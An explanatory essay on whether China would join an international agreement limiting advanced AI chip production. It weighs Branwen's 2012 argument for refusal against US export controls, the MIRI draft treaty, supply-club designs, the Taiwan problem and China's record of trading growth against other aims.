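# Would China Join an International Agreement Restricting Advanced Chip Production?

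## Advanced chips, who makes them, and the 2012 argument that China would refuse

An international agreement restricting advanced chip production would be a bargain among states to cap how many of the most powerful computer chips their factories make, or how capable those chips may be. The people who propose it mostly fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they have a practical reason for starting with chips. AI developers need these chips in very large numbers, only a few firms can make them, and a chip factory is much harder to hide or copy than a piece of software. Most such proposals need China's agreement, because China has the strongest AI industry outside the United States and has spent heavily on making chips of its own. The doubt that it would ever agree is older than the present AI industry. In 2012 the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, gave five reasons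 why China would refuse. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

### How firms make advanced chips

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations. Manufacturers build the transistors in layers on silicon discs, in factories called fabs. Each new generation of the manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area, so a chip does more calculations per second and per unit of electricity. An advanced chip is a processor made with the newest processes, which firms sell under names like "3-nanometre" (now more a brand name than a measurement). An AI chip is built for training or running large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones.

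Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's predictions fit a vast body of text and other data. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which developers can split among thousands of chips running at the same time. A single chip would need thousands of years to train the largest models. Answering millions of users' questions afterwards takes many more chips. Researchers call the amount of calculation that a stock of chips can perform "compute", and a developer who is short of it can make up only part of the difference with better methods or more electricity.

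The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's AI chips, including those of Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run very advanced processes. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML would need to sell these machines to China. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and supplies data fast enough for the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then mounts the stacks and the processor close together on one base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of packaging capacity can hold up output even when there are enough processors.

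Cost explains much of this concentration. Branwen cited an industry count of 20 manufacturers at the older 130-nanometre process and only 5 at 22 or 20 nanometres, which was new in 2012. An Intel fab cost about $3 billion in 2007, and TSMC's Fab 15 cost more than $9.3 billion five years later. In a later revision, he put the cost of TSMC's planned "1-nanometre" generation, due in 2028, at more than $32 billion.

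### US export controls since October 2022

The United States has used this concentration as leverage. Fabs everywhere rely on American equipment and design software, and Washington claims the right to license many goods that foreign firms make with American technology. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule aimed at China's whole advanced chip sector. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes that rule as covering advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and items for making semiconductors. Chinese buyers needed a licence for the best AI chips, as did Chinese fabs for the tools to make them. For Chinese-owned fabs producing more advanced processors, at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, officials would start from a presumption of denial. The 2023 revision tightened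 the performance limits, after Nvidia had designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the original ones.

Export controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) changed the rules for advanced computing items and chipmaking equipment. It also brought high-bandwidth memory under control, as another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, noted in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up tiered licensing for AI chip exports worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not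 enforce the rule. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that had extended the restrictions on certain listed firms to their affiliates.

The most conspicuous loosening of US export controls concerned Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works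 on.

Under these conditions, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take fab capacity away from them. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

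Far fewer Nvidia H200 chips reached China than the US government was willing to allow. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared ten firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that the firms had then pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. By November 2026, according to later Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

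On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s there in the quarter to 25 October, though that figure may include other Hopper chips (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

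One reason these reports give for Beijing's reluctance to take chips it could have had is that China wants to make chips and chipmaking tools itself, without foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Engadget mentions another reason, a worry that the chips contain hidden vulnerabilities, since they have to pass through American territory so that the US government can collect its 25 per cent charge.

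The rules in force at the end of 2026 are stricter again. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November covers remote access, which means renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre, often in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million. About 570 chips at the ceiling of the January rule would reach it, which is a small cluster by industry standards.

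The new rule also requires licences for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had been enforcing, has now been formally rescinded.

The United States adopted all of these measures unilaterally. An agreement to limit production would require China's consent and would bind American firms too.

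### The argument of 2012

Branwen wrote a decade earlier, about whole brain emulation, a hypothetical method in which a computer simulates a scanned human brain in detail. Some writers consider such emulations untrustworthy and a danger to human survival. Estimates of the computing power they would need ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second. An artificial intelligence that programmers designed from scratch might need much less, if they found efficient methods, so slower progress in hardware would make it more likely that designed AI came first. Branwen said he could not make the case for wanting that outcome. He assumed it was desirable for the sake of argument and asked whether governments could slow hardware progress by regulating fabs. Developers have since built AI systems that also need enormous amounts of compute, so his reasoning about fabs is now relevant to AI in general.

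He thought regulation was technically feasible because fabs are few and fragile. In December 2010, a 0.07-second power interruption at one Toshiba memory plant led the company to warn that its shipments could fall by as much as a fifth over two months. Fabs are also hard to hide because they are large and use so much electricity and purified water, and in 2012 all the leading ones appeared to be within reach of American air power. But the United States had declined to strike the Soviet nuclear programme when the case for doing so was far stronger, and he concluded with "~100% confidence" that no state would attack a fab by conventional military means to delay AI, which left regulation by agreement.

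His section "The China Question" begins from a forecast by the architect of the Loongson, a Chinese processor, that it would catch up with Intel's in about 20 years, by 2031. By 2041, then, the leading fabs might all be in mainland China, at about the time when brain emulation might become possible, and China was one of the few countries whose forces could stand up to the US Air Force. Would China "buy into any plan which the West somehow managed to agree on"? He thought the possibility remote. His reasons can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

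1. Economic growth is the Chinese government's chief mandate, and the government opposes anything that might sabotage it.
2. Corruption and rent-seeking are common in China, especially around prestige projects and very large businesses. (Rent-seeking is gaining income from privileges the state grants, such as subsidies, licences or protection, rather than from producing more.) Fabs represent enormous capital with even larger corporations behind it, and those interests could defeat an agreement.
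3. China sees international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it, and it meets outside requests with reflexive nationalism. A related view, which Branwen found in the widely read Chinese text *Unrestricted Warfare*, treats agreements as a form of legal warfare.
4. China feels entitled to do whatever Western countries did during their own development. It has argued this way about carbon emissions and could do so about fabs.
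5. China has little fear of the technology, and may even be culturally more at ease with robots, so it has no motive to accept costs that are concrete and near.
6. Therefore China would very probably not join.

Branwen gave no evidence for the first two of these premises, perhaps because he thought them obvious. He based the third on a general impression and one book, and the fourth on the climate negotiations. He marked the fifth as speculative and supported it with a claim that some Japanese people make about Japan.

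The inference is also open to doubt. He granted that all five traits could change and expected many to change before 2040, but he did not believe all of them would. This assumes that China could join only if all five changed. Governments sometimes sign agreements that they distrust, or that slow their economic growth, if they get enough in return. One strong reason to join might outweigh several reasons to refuse, and his list contains no reasons to join. The argument also doesn't specify the agreement's terms, whereas modern treaty drafts do.

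Branwen had cited the limited spread of nuclear weapons as an encouraging precedent. An early commenter on the forum where he posted a summary of the essay replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had imposed no controls on the five states already making such weapons. Those five gained by keeping others out and had the means to do so. An agreement to stop progress in chips, by contrast, would immediately disadvantage every country that signed. The commenter expected that the main producers would never agree and that, even if they did, China would disregard the danger and go ahead with its own efforts.

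Branwen asked in reply how many decades China would need to catch up, but did not give an estimate himself. He understood China's existing designs to derive from industrial espionage against Intel and its competitor AMD. He argued that if the United States or a world government actively opposed China, it could not use foreign suppliers for any of the hundreds or thousands of specialised steps in making a modern chip, let alone improving on one.

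This answer shifts the question from whether China would refuse to whether a refusal would matter, and argues that it would not matter much for a long time. That is hard to reconcile with the essay, where the problem arises because Chinese fabs catch up by 2031. The two are compatible if the essay's forecast assumed that China could buy foreign tools, since the answer assumed that it could not. US export controls have partly tested how China fares without those tools since October 2022. How far China still lags also affects what it would lose by agreeing.

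The largest gap in the five premises is the United States. Branwen did discuss Chinese military power, but only as an obstacle to enforcement. He also observed that Washington subsidised chip research during the Cold War because it saw computing as a major advantage over the Soviet Union, but he never applied this reasoning to China. A Chinese government that had no worries about growth and no chip lobby to placate, trusted treaties, bore no grudge about the past and feared AI a good deal might still refuse a limit if it believed the limit would leave it weaker than the United States. Its concern would be its relative position rather than how well it did in absolute terms.

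The rivalry between the United States and China was easy to leave out of the argument in 2012, but by 2026 both sides were talking about it openly. Even when it loosened the rules for the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". On the day the remote-access rule came out, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that America's best AI chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). After a cordial meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping that same week, Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, said it would not alter the American choice of "strategic competition with China" (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). The same article reports that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against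 the new controls.

However, rivalry could also give China a reason to agree. A limit that held American firms back more than Chinese ones would improve China's relative position, even if it slowed China's growth somewhat. The Chinese government might accept slower growth if it cared enough about its relative position.

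## What an agreement could restrict and what joining it would mean

Whether a limit would hold American firms back more than Chinese ones depends on what it covers, and the proposals differ considerably. For chip manufacturing alone, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists watching for new fabs being built, restricting their tools and materials, inspecting them to check that they make no more than an agreed number of chips, and shutting them down. China might accept some of these measures and refuse others, so whether it would join depends on the terms. "Joining" is also ambiguous, since governments sometimes sign agreements they never ratify, or ratify agreements and then evade them.

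### Four designs

Most proposals follow one of four designs or mix several of them.

| Design | What China would stop | What China would disclose or admit | What China would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt to new advanced chips | All production of such chips in its own fabs | Checks that its fabs are idle or making only other chips | An end to new chips for American firms |
| A ceiling on yearly output | Expansion beyond its share | Production figures, and inspectors to confirm them | A ceiling on American supply, and some new chips every year |
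| Monitored production without a ceiling | Unrecorded production and sales | The whereabouts of each AI chip, from the fab to the data centre | The same information about American chips |
| A supply club | Nothing in its own fabs, but some risky AI training | Chip registers and rules for AI developers, open to outside checks | The right to buy the best foreign chips |

Halting production requires the largest sacrifice but the least disclosure, because other countries can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether a fab is running. That monitoring is enough only if the whole fab shuts. The processes that make AI chips also make phone processors, so a government that wanted to keep its phone industry would have to let inspectors check what each fab was producing.

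A halt would also leave existing chips where they are, and few of them are in China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million, or about one in eighteen, to China. A halt would therefore preserve China's disadvantage at first. The gap might later shrink, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years and nobody could replace them, although their owners would presumably try to use them for longer.

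A ceiling on yearly output would let fabs keep producing up to an agreed limit. Member states would have to agree on how to divide the total, which is a large dispute in itself, and on what to count. Capping the number of chips would achieve little if each new generation could do twice the work of the last, so an effective limit would have to cap total computing power or restrict improvements in chip design.

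Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production and only two would cap it. However, four of the eight are studies of verification rather than full agreements, and both proposals with caps are among the other four.

Under monitored production, fabs could make as many chips as they liked, as long as inspectors knew where each one went. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few firms make the chips and a covert data centre may be hard to find. Inspectors would count the chips in known data centres or watch new chips leave the fab. Security cameras or tamper-resistant features on the chips would show whether they stayed where they should. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes would help inspectors check what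 a fab claimed to have made.

Under such a scheme, China could keep all its production but would have to reveal how many working AI chips its fabs make. American officials would then know how well their export controls were working.

### The November 2025 draft treaty

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using current AI systems but not develop much more capable ones. Chip production would be monitored and could be capped, and non-members would face a chip embargo.

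Article I reserves AI chips, and the capacity to make them, for member states under supervision. Article II defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. The 28-nanometre process was already slightly behind the newest ones when Branwen wrote in 2012, so the definition covers a great many ordinary chips. AI chips are a subset of advanced chips with no sharp boundary, and the draft's rules for them are much stricter.

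Article III would give China a veto, which it has not had under any US export rule. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and either country could overrule the technical body that coordinates inspections.

Article IV prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. To make this limit enforceable, Article V requires each member state to find and register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold in the new US remote-access rule is about 47 times higher, measured by total processing performance. China would have 120 days to list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. After that it would have to update the list at least every 90 days and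 give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Article VI, on production, would require monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reached a registered data centre. It would cover high-bandwidth memory as well as processors. Any plant that could not be tracked would have to stop making AI chips until inspectors could track it.

The Executive Council could also limit total annual production, so that no country built up enough capacity to leave the agreement and develop superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues intend the limit to allow for replacing old chips and "modest expansion". They also discuss banning new AI chips altogether if monitoring proved infeasible, but prefer to continue production because the chips could bring benefits.

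Under the same article, member states could normally sell AI chips to one another. Sales of AI chips, or of tools for making them, to non-members would face a presumption of denial, and non-members would need permission to buy even ordinary advanced chips. If all the main suppliers joined and China did not, China would lose far more than it has under US export controls.

But joining might not get China the tools it wants. Even between member states, selling equipment for making AI chips would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States could keep blocking sales of ASML's EUV machines. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a country from joining, building up its industry and then leaving. They explain that chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce them for many.

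Article VIII could be a further obstacle to Chinese self-sufficiency. It restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into more efficient designs, but its wording leaves unclear whether this covers a Chinese firm reinventing a process that TSMC already uses. If it does, China would be agreeing to stay behind; otherwise, the article would hold back the leading firms most, and China could catch up. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, but that loss would improve China's relative position.

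Under Articles VII and X, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to registered data centres, supported by cameras and measurements of power use. The technical body could also require devices that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, could have less intrusive arrangements. A member state that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so as drafted, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory.

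### A supply club, and a scheme of chip controls

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the sale of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the chips agreement, an equivalent agency would set standards for AI. Only countries that tracked their chips and regulated their largest training runs to those standards could buy the best AI chips in large quantities.

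Belfield would build this agreement on the US export controls, which he describes as aimed specifically at China, but the agreement would offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips. He argued in 2024 that this made it less antagonistic than the controls, which cut off access completely. That comparison is out of date now that the US has begun to license H200 exports to China.

Belfield thinks the new agency would probably consist of US allies without China, because of antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to the export controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. China would then have to satisfy an agency in which it had no vote. In a later phase, the chips it bought might stop working unless someone abroad kept renewing their digital certificates.

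Access to foreign chips looks like a smaller reward for joining than it did in 2024, now that Beijing has turned away most of the H200s it could have had. The other members might offer something better, but a government pursuing self-sufficiency would still be wary of depending on it.

China could also stay out and lose little more, since it already faces the export controls. The club would limit what Chinese fabs produce only by withholding tools, so it would hardly be a production limit for China. China's refusal wouldn't stop the club from working as long as Chinese chips remained well behind.

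Koopmanschap and Barten proposed a scheme with three parts in July 2026. Chip tracking would follow each AI chip from fabrication to a monitored data centre. Transfer controls would create a presumption against any sale outside the scheme. Fab controls would halt production at plants that inspectors could not track and restrict sales of chipmaking tools. In the worst case, production of new AI chips could stop everywhere, which they consider feasible because the supply chain is concentrated.

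Koopmanschap and Barten cite Gregory Allen's analysis of US export controls, *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), for the presumption against outside sales. The same measures could serve an agreement with China or a blockade of it, depending on who ran the scheme and how China and the United States checked each other's enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address either matter because they are concerned only with technical feasibility.

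### Signing, ratifying, complying, evading and withdrawing

Whatever the terms, China could join in a weak sense, by signing the agreement, or in a strong sense, by binding itself to it. Signing shows that a government approves of the text and, under the law of treaties, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratification. Accession, the act by which a state binds itself, usually requires a further decision at home. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent.

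A country can sign a treaty and still not ratify it decades later. China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. The MIRI draft has no article on signature or ratification, although several of its deadlines run from the day it enters into force.

Governments can also cooperate without joining a treaty. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state. Governments would then make confidential yearly disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Negotiations about chip production would come only in the third stage, and binding rules in the fourth. A report that China had joined an AI agreement might therefore refer to a declaration that did not restrict chip production.

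After joining an agreement like the MIRI draft, the Chinese government would have to locate privately owned chips, move many small clusters into monitored buildings and penalise researchers who worked on prohibited topics. A state that wanted to evade these duties could hide chips or exploit the agreement's wording. For example, its firms might pass off an AI chip as an ordinary processor or keep each cluster just under the limit of 16 H100s, though Article V forbids breaking up clusters for this purpose.

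Joining the MIRI agreement would be hard to reverse because of what a state must give up to leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article XV of the draft has a similar clause with 12 months' notice, but the departing state must use those months to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft counts chips made at 28 nanometres or finer as advanced, so read literally, the requirement would cover much of a modern chip industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

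A state that left would also remain subject to Article XII, which permits member states to stop the development of superintelligence by sabotage and, as a last resort, by military strikes. A government unsure whether it would want to stay permanently might therefore refuse to join. But the exit terms would bind the United States too, and China might value them for that reason.

### Taiwan

Any agreement that covers most of the world's advanced chips has to cover Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. Beijing claims the island as part of China and objects to treating it as a separate state, but the government in Taipei controls it. Beijing therefore cannot let inspectors into TSMC's fabs or make the company comply, both of which an agreement would require.

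If Taiwan signed as a state, China would have to accept it as one or stay out. Belfield counts Taiwan among the states that would take part in the Secure Chips Agreement, which alone might keep China from joining. If China signed on Taiwan's behalf, the United States would be conceding China's claim to Taiwan in a treaty, and inspectors would be no closer to gaining access there.

Scher and colleagues suggest a way around this, based on nuclear policy. By their account, Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has said several times that it considers itself bound by its principles. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about chips and open its fabs to inspectors without becoming a member state.

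This might work, but the nuclear arrangement dates from the early 1970s, when Washington still recognised the government in Taipei as the government of China. Beijing would have to agree to a new arrangement, and it has much more at stake in the supervision of TSMC than it ever had in the supervision of Taiwan's nuclear plants.

The World Trade Organization provides another precedent. It admits "separate customs territories" as well as states, and Taiwan joined as one in January 2002, a few weeks after China. A chip agreement could admit chip-producing territories in the same way. But Beijing tolerated this arrangement when it badly wanted to join the organisation itself, and it may not want a chip agreement nearly as much.

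Leaving Taiwan's status vague would cause problems in the detailed rules. Article VI of the MIRI draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips or the tools for making them to "entities outside a Party State". If Taiwan is neither a member state nor part of one, the article, read literally, would cut TSMC off from ASML's machines. If TSMC counts as inside a member state, that state can only be China. The negotiators would need to write an exception for Taiwan and refer to Taiwan by a name that both governments could accept.

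Article XII is more dangerous. It lets a member state destroy AI hardware by force in some circumstances, including hardware owned by non-members. It forbids annexation and using such force as a pretext for acquiring territory, but Beijing does not accept that taking control of Taiwan would be annexation.

A ceiling on output would also require the member states to decide which country's output includes the chips TSMC makes. If they counted by place of manufacture and treated Taiwan as part of China, China would appear to make most of the world's AI chips, although its own companies cannot freely buy them. If they counted by the nationality of the firm that designs the chip, most of those chips would be American, because Nvidia designs so many of them. The MIRI draft avoids the problem for existing chips by registering them where they are installed. Its optional ceiling on total annual production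 has no rule for dividing the total among countries, so the two governments would have to choose a counting method as soon as they used the ceiling. China could hardly accept a method that left out the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia, since those are the chips it would most want to limit.

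## Economic growth as a reason to refuse

A production limit would also do China some harm at home, however the negotiators count TSMC's chips. Branwen's first premise, about growth as the government's chief mandate, combines a political claim that Chinese leaders put growth above their other aims and an economic claim that limiting chips would noticeably reduce growth. Even leaders who cared only about growth could accept a limit that barely reduced it.

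### Performance legitimacy

The political claim draws on the theory of performance legitimacy. The Chinese Communist Party can't justify its rule by winning competitive elections, as an elected government can, so on this theory people accept its rule because of its results, above all rising living standards. If incomes stop rising, people have less reason to put up with one-party rule. *Covid-19 and the Moving Target of a Moderately Prosperous Society* (Holbig, 2021) quotes a British observer making this point: "Reduced prosperity is reduced legitimacy." Leaders who know that their legitimacy depends on prosperity will, on this theory, protect growth.

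Holbig finds this too mechanical. She traces the Party's promise of a "moderately prosperous society", which Deng Xiaoping turned into a plan to quadruple GDP between 1980 and 2000. China reached that target in 1995. Later leaders kept the phrase but changed how they measured it. Doubling GDP in a decade takes growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. When growth was at risk of falling below 7 per cent in 2014, Xi Jinping introduced the "New Normal", meaning slower growth of better quality.

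The next plan still promised to double 2010 GDP by 2020. China had done so by the end of 2017 before adjusting for inflation, but was going to fall short after adjusting for it, according to BOFIT (2020), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. A government this free to redefine success can withstand a fair amount of bad news, and Holbig argues that the slump of 2020 did not cause the loss of legitimacy that observers had expected. But she relies mainly on official language and statistics, which are better evidence of what leaders claimed than of what people believed.

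Other scholars doubt that public contentment follows growth at all. The Diplomat's *Where Does the CCP's Legitimacy Come From* (2015) discusses a paper that found the well-being of China's economic elites to be unrelated, or even inversely related, to national growth. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder thought this contradicted the idea of performance legitimacy. But unhappy people may still support a government, or see no alternative to it. *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* (Eaton and Hasmath, 2020) cites research from China and the post-Soviet countries suggesting that growth and rising incomes cannot sustain support on their own in the long run, partly because people keep changing the standard by which they judge the government.

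*Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* attributes China's success partly to social policy and to the state's ability to change course when earlier policies had bad side effects. If that is right, leaders whose legitimacy depends on performance have a reason to avoid any treaty that is hard to leave, even if it would cost the economy little.

China's leaders might protect growth even if they don't need it to stay in power. The National Interest opinion piece *No, China's Communist Party Is Not Running on Borrowed Money* argues that they have used growth to justify the Party's rule for so long that they cannot imagine keeping power without it. Whether China would join an agreement depends more on what its leaders believe than on whether they are right. The best evidence of what they believe is how they have acted when growth conflicted with their other goals.

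### Growth against its targets

Since the early 1990s, an annual GDP target has guided economic planning and the goals Beijing sets for local leaders, according to The China Project's *China abandons GDP growth target* (2020). The government dropped the target in May 2020. Xi said it would have been about 6 per cent without the pandemic, BOFIT reported. The target returned the next year, after well-connected economists argued that policy needed an "anchor" (BNN Bloomberg's *Why China Can't End Its Romance With GDP Growth Target*).

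| Year | Target (per cent) | Official growth as first published (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 2.3 |
| 2021 | above 6 | 8.1 |
| 2022 | about 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | about 5 | 5.2 |
| 2024 | about 5 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | about 5 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 4.5 to 5 | 4.6 (January to September) |

The government intervenes when it looks likely to miss its growth target. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) write that by December 2024 the Politburo, the Party's top committee of about two dozen people, was again optimistic about meeting that year's target, partly because of interventions late in the year. In autumn 2026 the risk of another miss led to mortgage subsidies and support for infrastructure investment, an analyst told AFP (Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s economy grows 4.5 percent, beating expectations* (2026)). Official growth figures deserve some suspicion because the officials who must reach the target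 help produce them. Holbig cites foreign estimates of 2.3 to 4 per cent for years in the mid-2010s when the official figure was near 7.

### Three losses the government accepted

In August 2020 regulators imposed borrowing limits, the "three red lines", on large property developers. A developer could not borrow freely if its liabilities exceeded 70 per cent of its assets (excluding advance payments from buyers), if its net debt exceeded its equity, or if its cash did not cover its short-term debt. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted in December 2021, and many others followed. By common estimates, property and the industries that supply it made up about a quarter of the economy at the time.

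The slump continued after the government relaxed its policy in late 2022. Investment in property development fell by 17.2 per cent in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*, and by another 20.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 (Free Press Journal's *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026)). Chinese leaders had accepted a slowdown, but probably not one this deep. They were also trying to prevent a debt crisis that might have reduced growth more later, so a government that put growth first and looked far enough ahead could have adopted the same policy.

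The action against internet platforms began in November 2020, when regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, and in July they removed the ride-hailing firm Didi from app stores, days after it had listed in New York. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars on paper. The effect on GDP was much smaller and is hard to separate from the effects of other events that year.

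The timing also made the action unlikely to cause China to miss a growth target. China had no target in 2020, and BNN Bloomberg pointed out that the slump early that year made the 2021 target easy to meet. When growth weakened in 2022, officials promised to support the platforms.

The COVID restrictions of 2022 are harder to reconcile with Branwen's premise. In March the government had set a growth target of about 5.5 per cent. That spring Shanghai, a city of 25 million people, locked down for about two months, and by July the Politburo no longer mentioned reaching the target in its statement on the economy. The economy grew 3 per cent that year. The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points was worth nearly 3 trillion yuan, although the property slump caused part of it. The leadership could see the cost but kept the restrictions for months, then abandoned them in December after street protests,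 when infections were spreading despite them.

So Chinese leaders will sometimes give up growth, even a lot of it, for an aim they consider important enough. The aims here were financial stability, control over private companies and disease control. But each time the government chose the policy itself and was free to relax it when the economic cost rose, and eventually did so. Under the MIRI draft, China would need American consent to relax a limit, and leaving would be slow and costly.

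### Security and self-sufficiency beside growth

Since the original premise fits these cases badly, a defender of Branwen's argument could amend it to say that China now ranks security and self-sufficiency alongside growth and would refuse anything that threatens any of the three. The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–30), adopted in October 2025, support this by calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a list of technologies that begins with chips. The previous plan had already omitted the usual growth target for the full five years. The growth target for 2026 is the lowest in decades, though this may only mean that planners expect slower growth whatever they do.

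The amended premise also fits Beijing's reluctance to import the H200. The original premise does not explain that reluctance, since those chips would have helped Chinese AI firms immediately.

The amendment removes one obstacle to a chip agreement and creates another. If growth is only one aim among several, losing it is less likely to make China refuse. But a halt or a tight ceiling would stop Chinese fabs from expanding just as the plan directs money and engineers towards them. A supply club would serve growth at the expense of self-sufficiency. Monitored production without a ceiling directly threatens neither, so any objection to it would have to rest on concerns about secrecy or on distrust.

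The "AI Plus" policy, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, links AI to economic growth. It calls for AI in research, industry, consumption and public services, and sets a goal of more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These goals are about using AI widely rather than building the most capable systems, so an agreement like the MIRI draft, which would let people keep using current AI, might leave much of the policy intact. But running AI for hundreds of millions of people and firms takes many chips, so a complete halt to chip production would conflict with AI Plus far more than a limit on training would.

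### The chips China makes and sells

China made 484.3 billion chips in 2025, 10.9 per cent more than the year before (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*). It made another 279.8 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase of 23.1 per cent (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026*, 2026). In these totals, an AI processor with tens of billions of transistors and a simple chip that regulates the voltage in a kettle each count as one chip.

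Most of the chips China exports are memory or older-generation chips of the kind used in cars, household appliances and chargers. In 2025 it exported 349.5 billion chips for $201.9 billion (The Star's *As China’s US exports plunge in 2025, Beijing banks on diversification* (2026)), an average of 58 cents each, whereas an Nvidia H100 cost about $31,000. Foreign companies make some of these exports in China; Samsung, for example, has a large memory plant in Xi'an.

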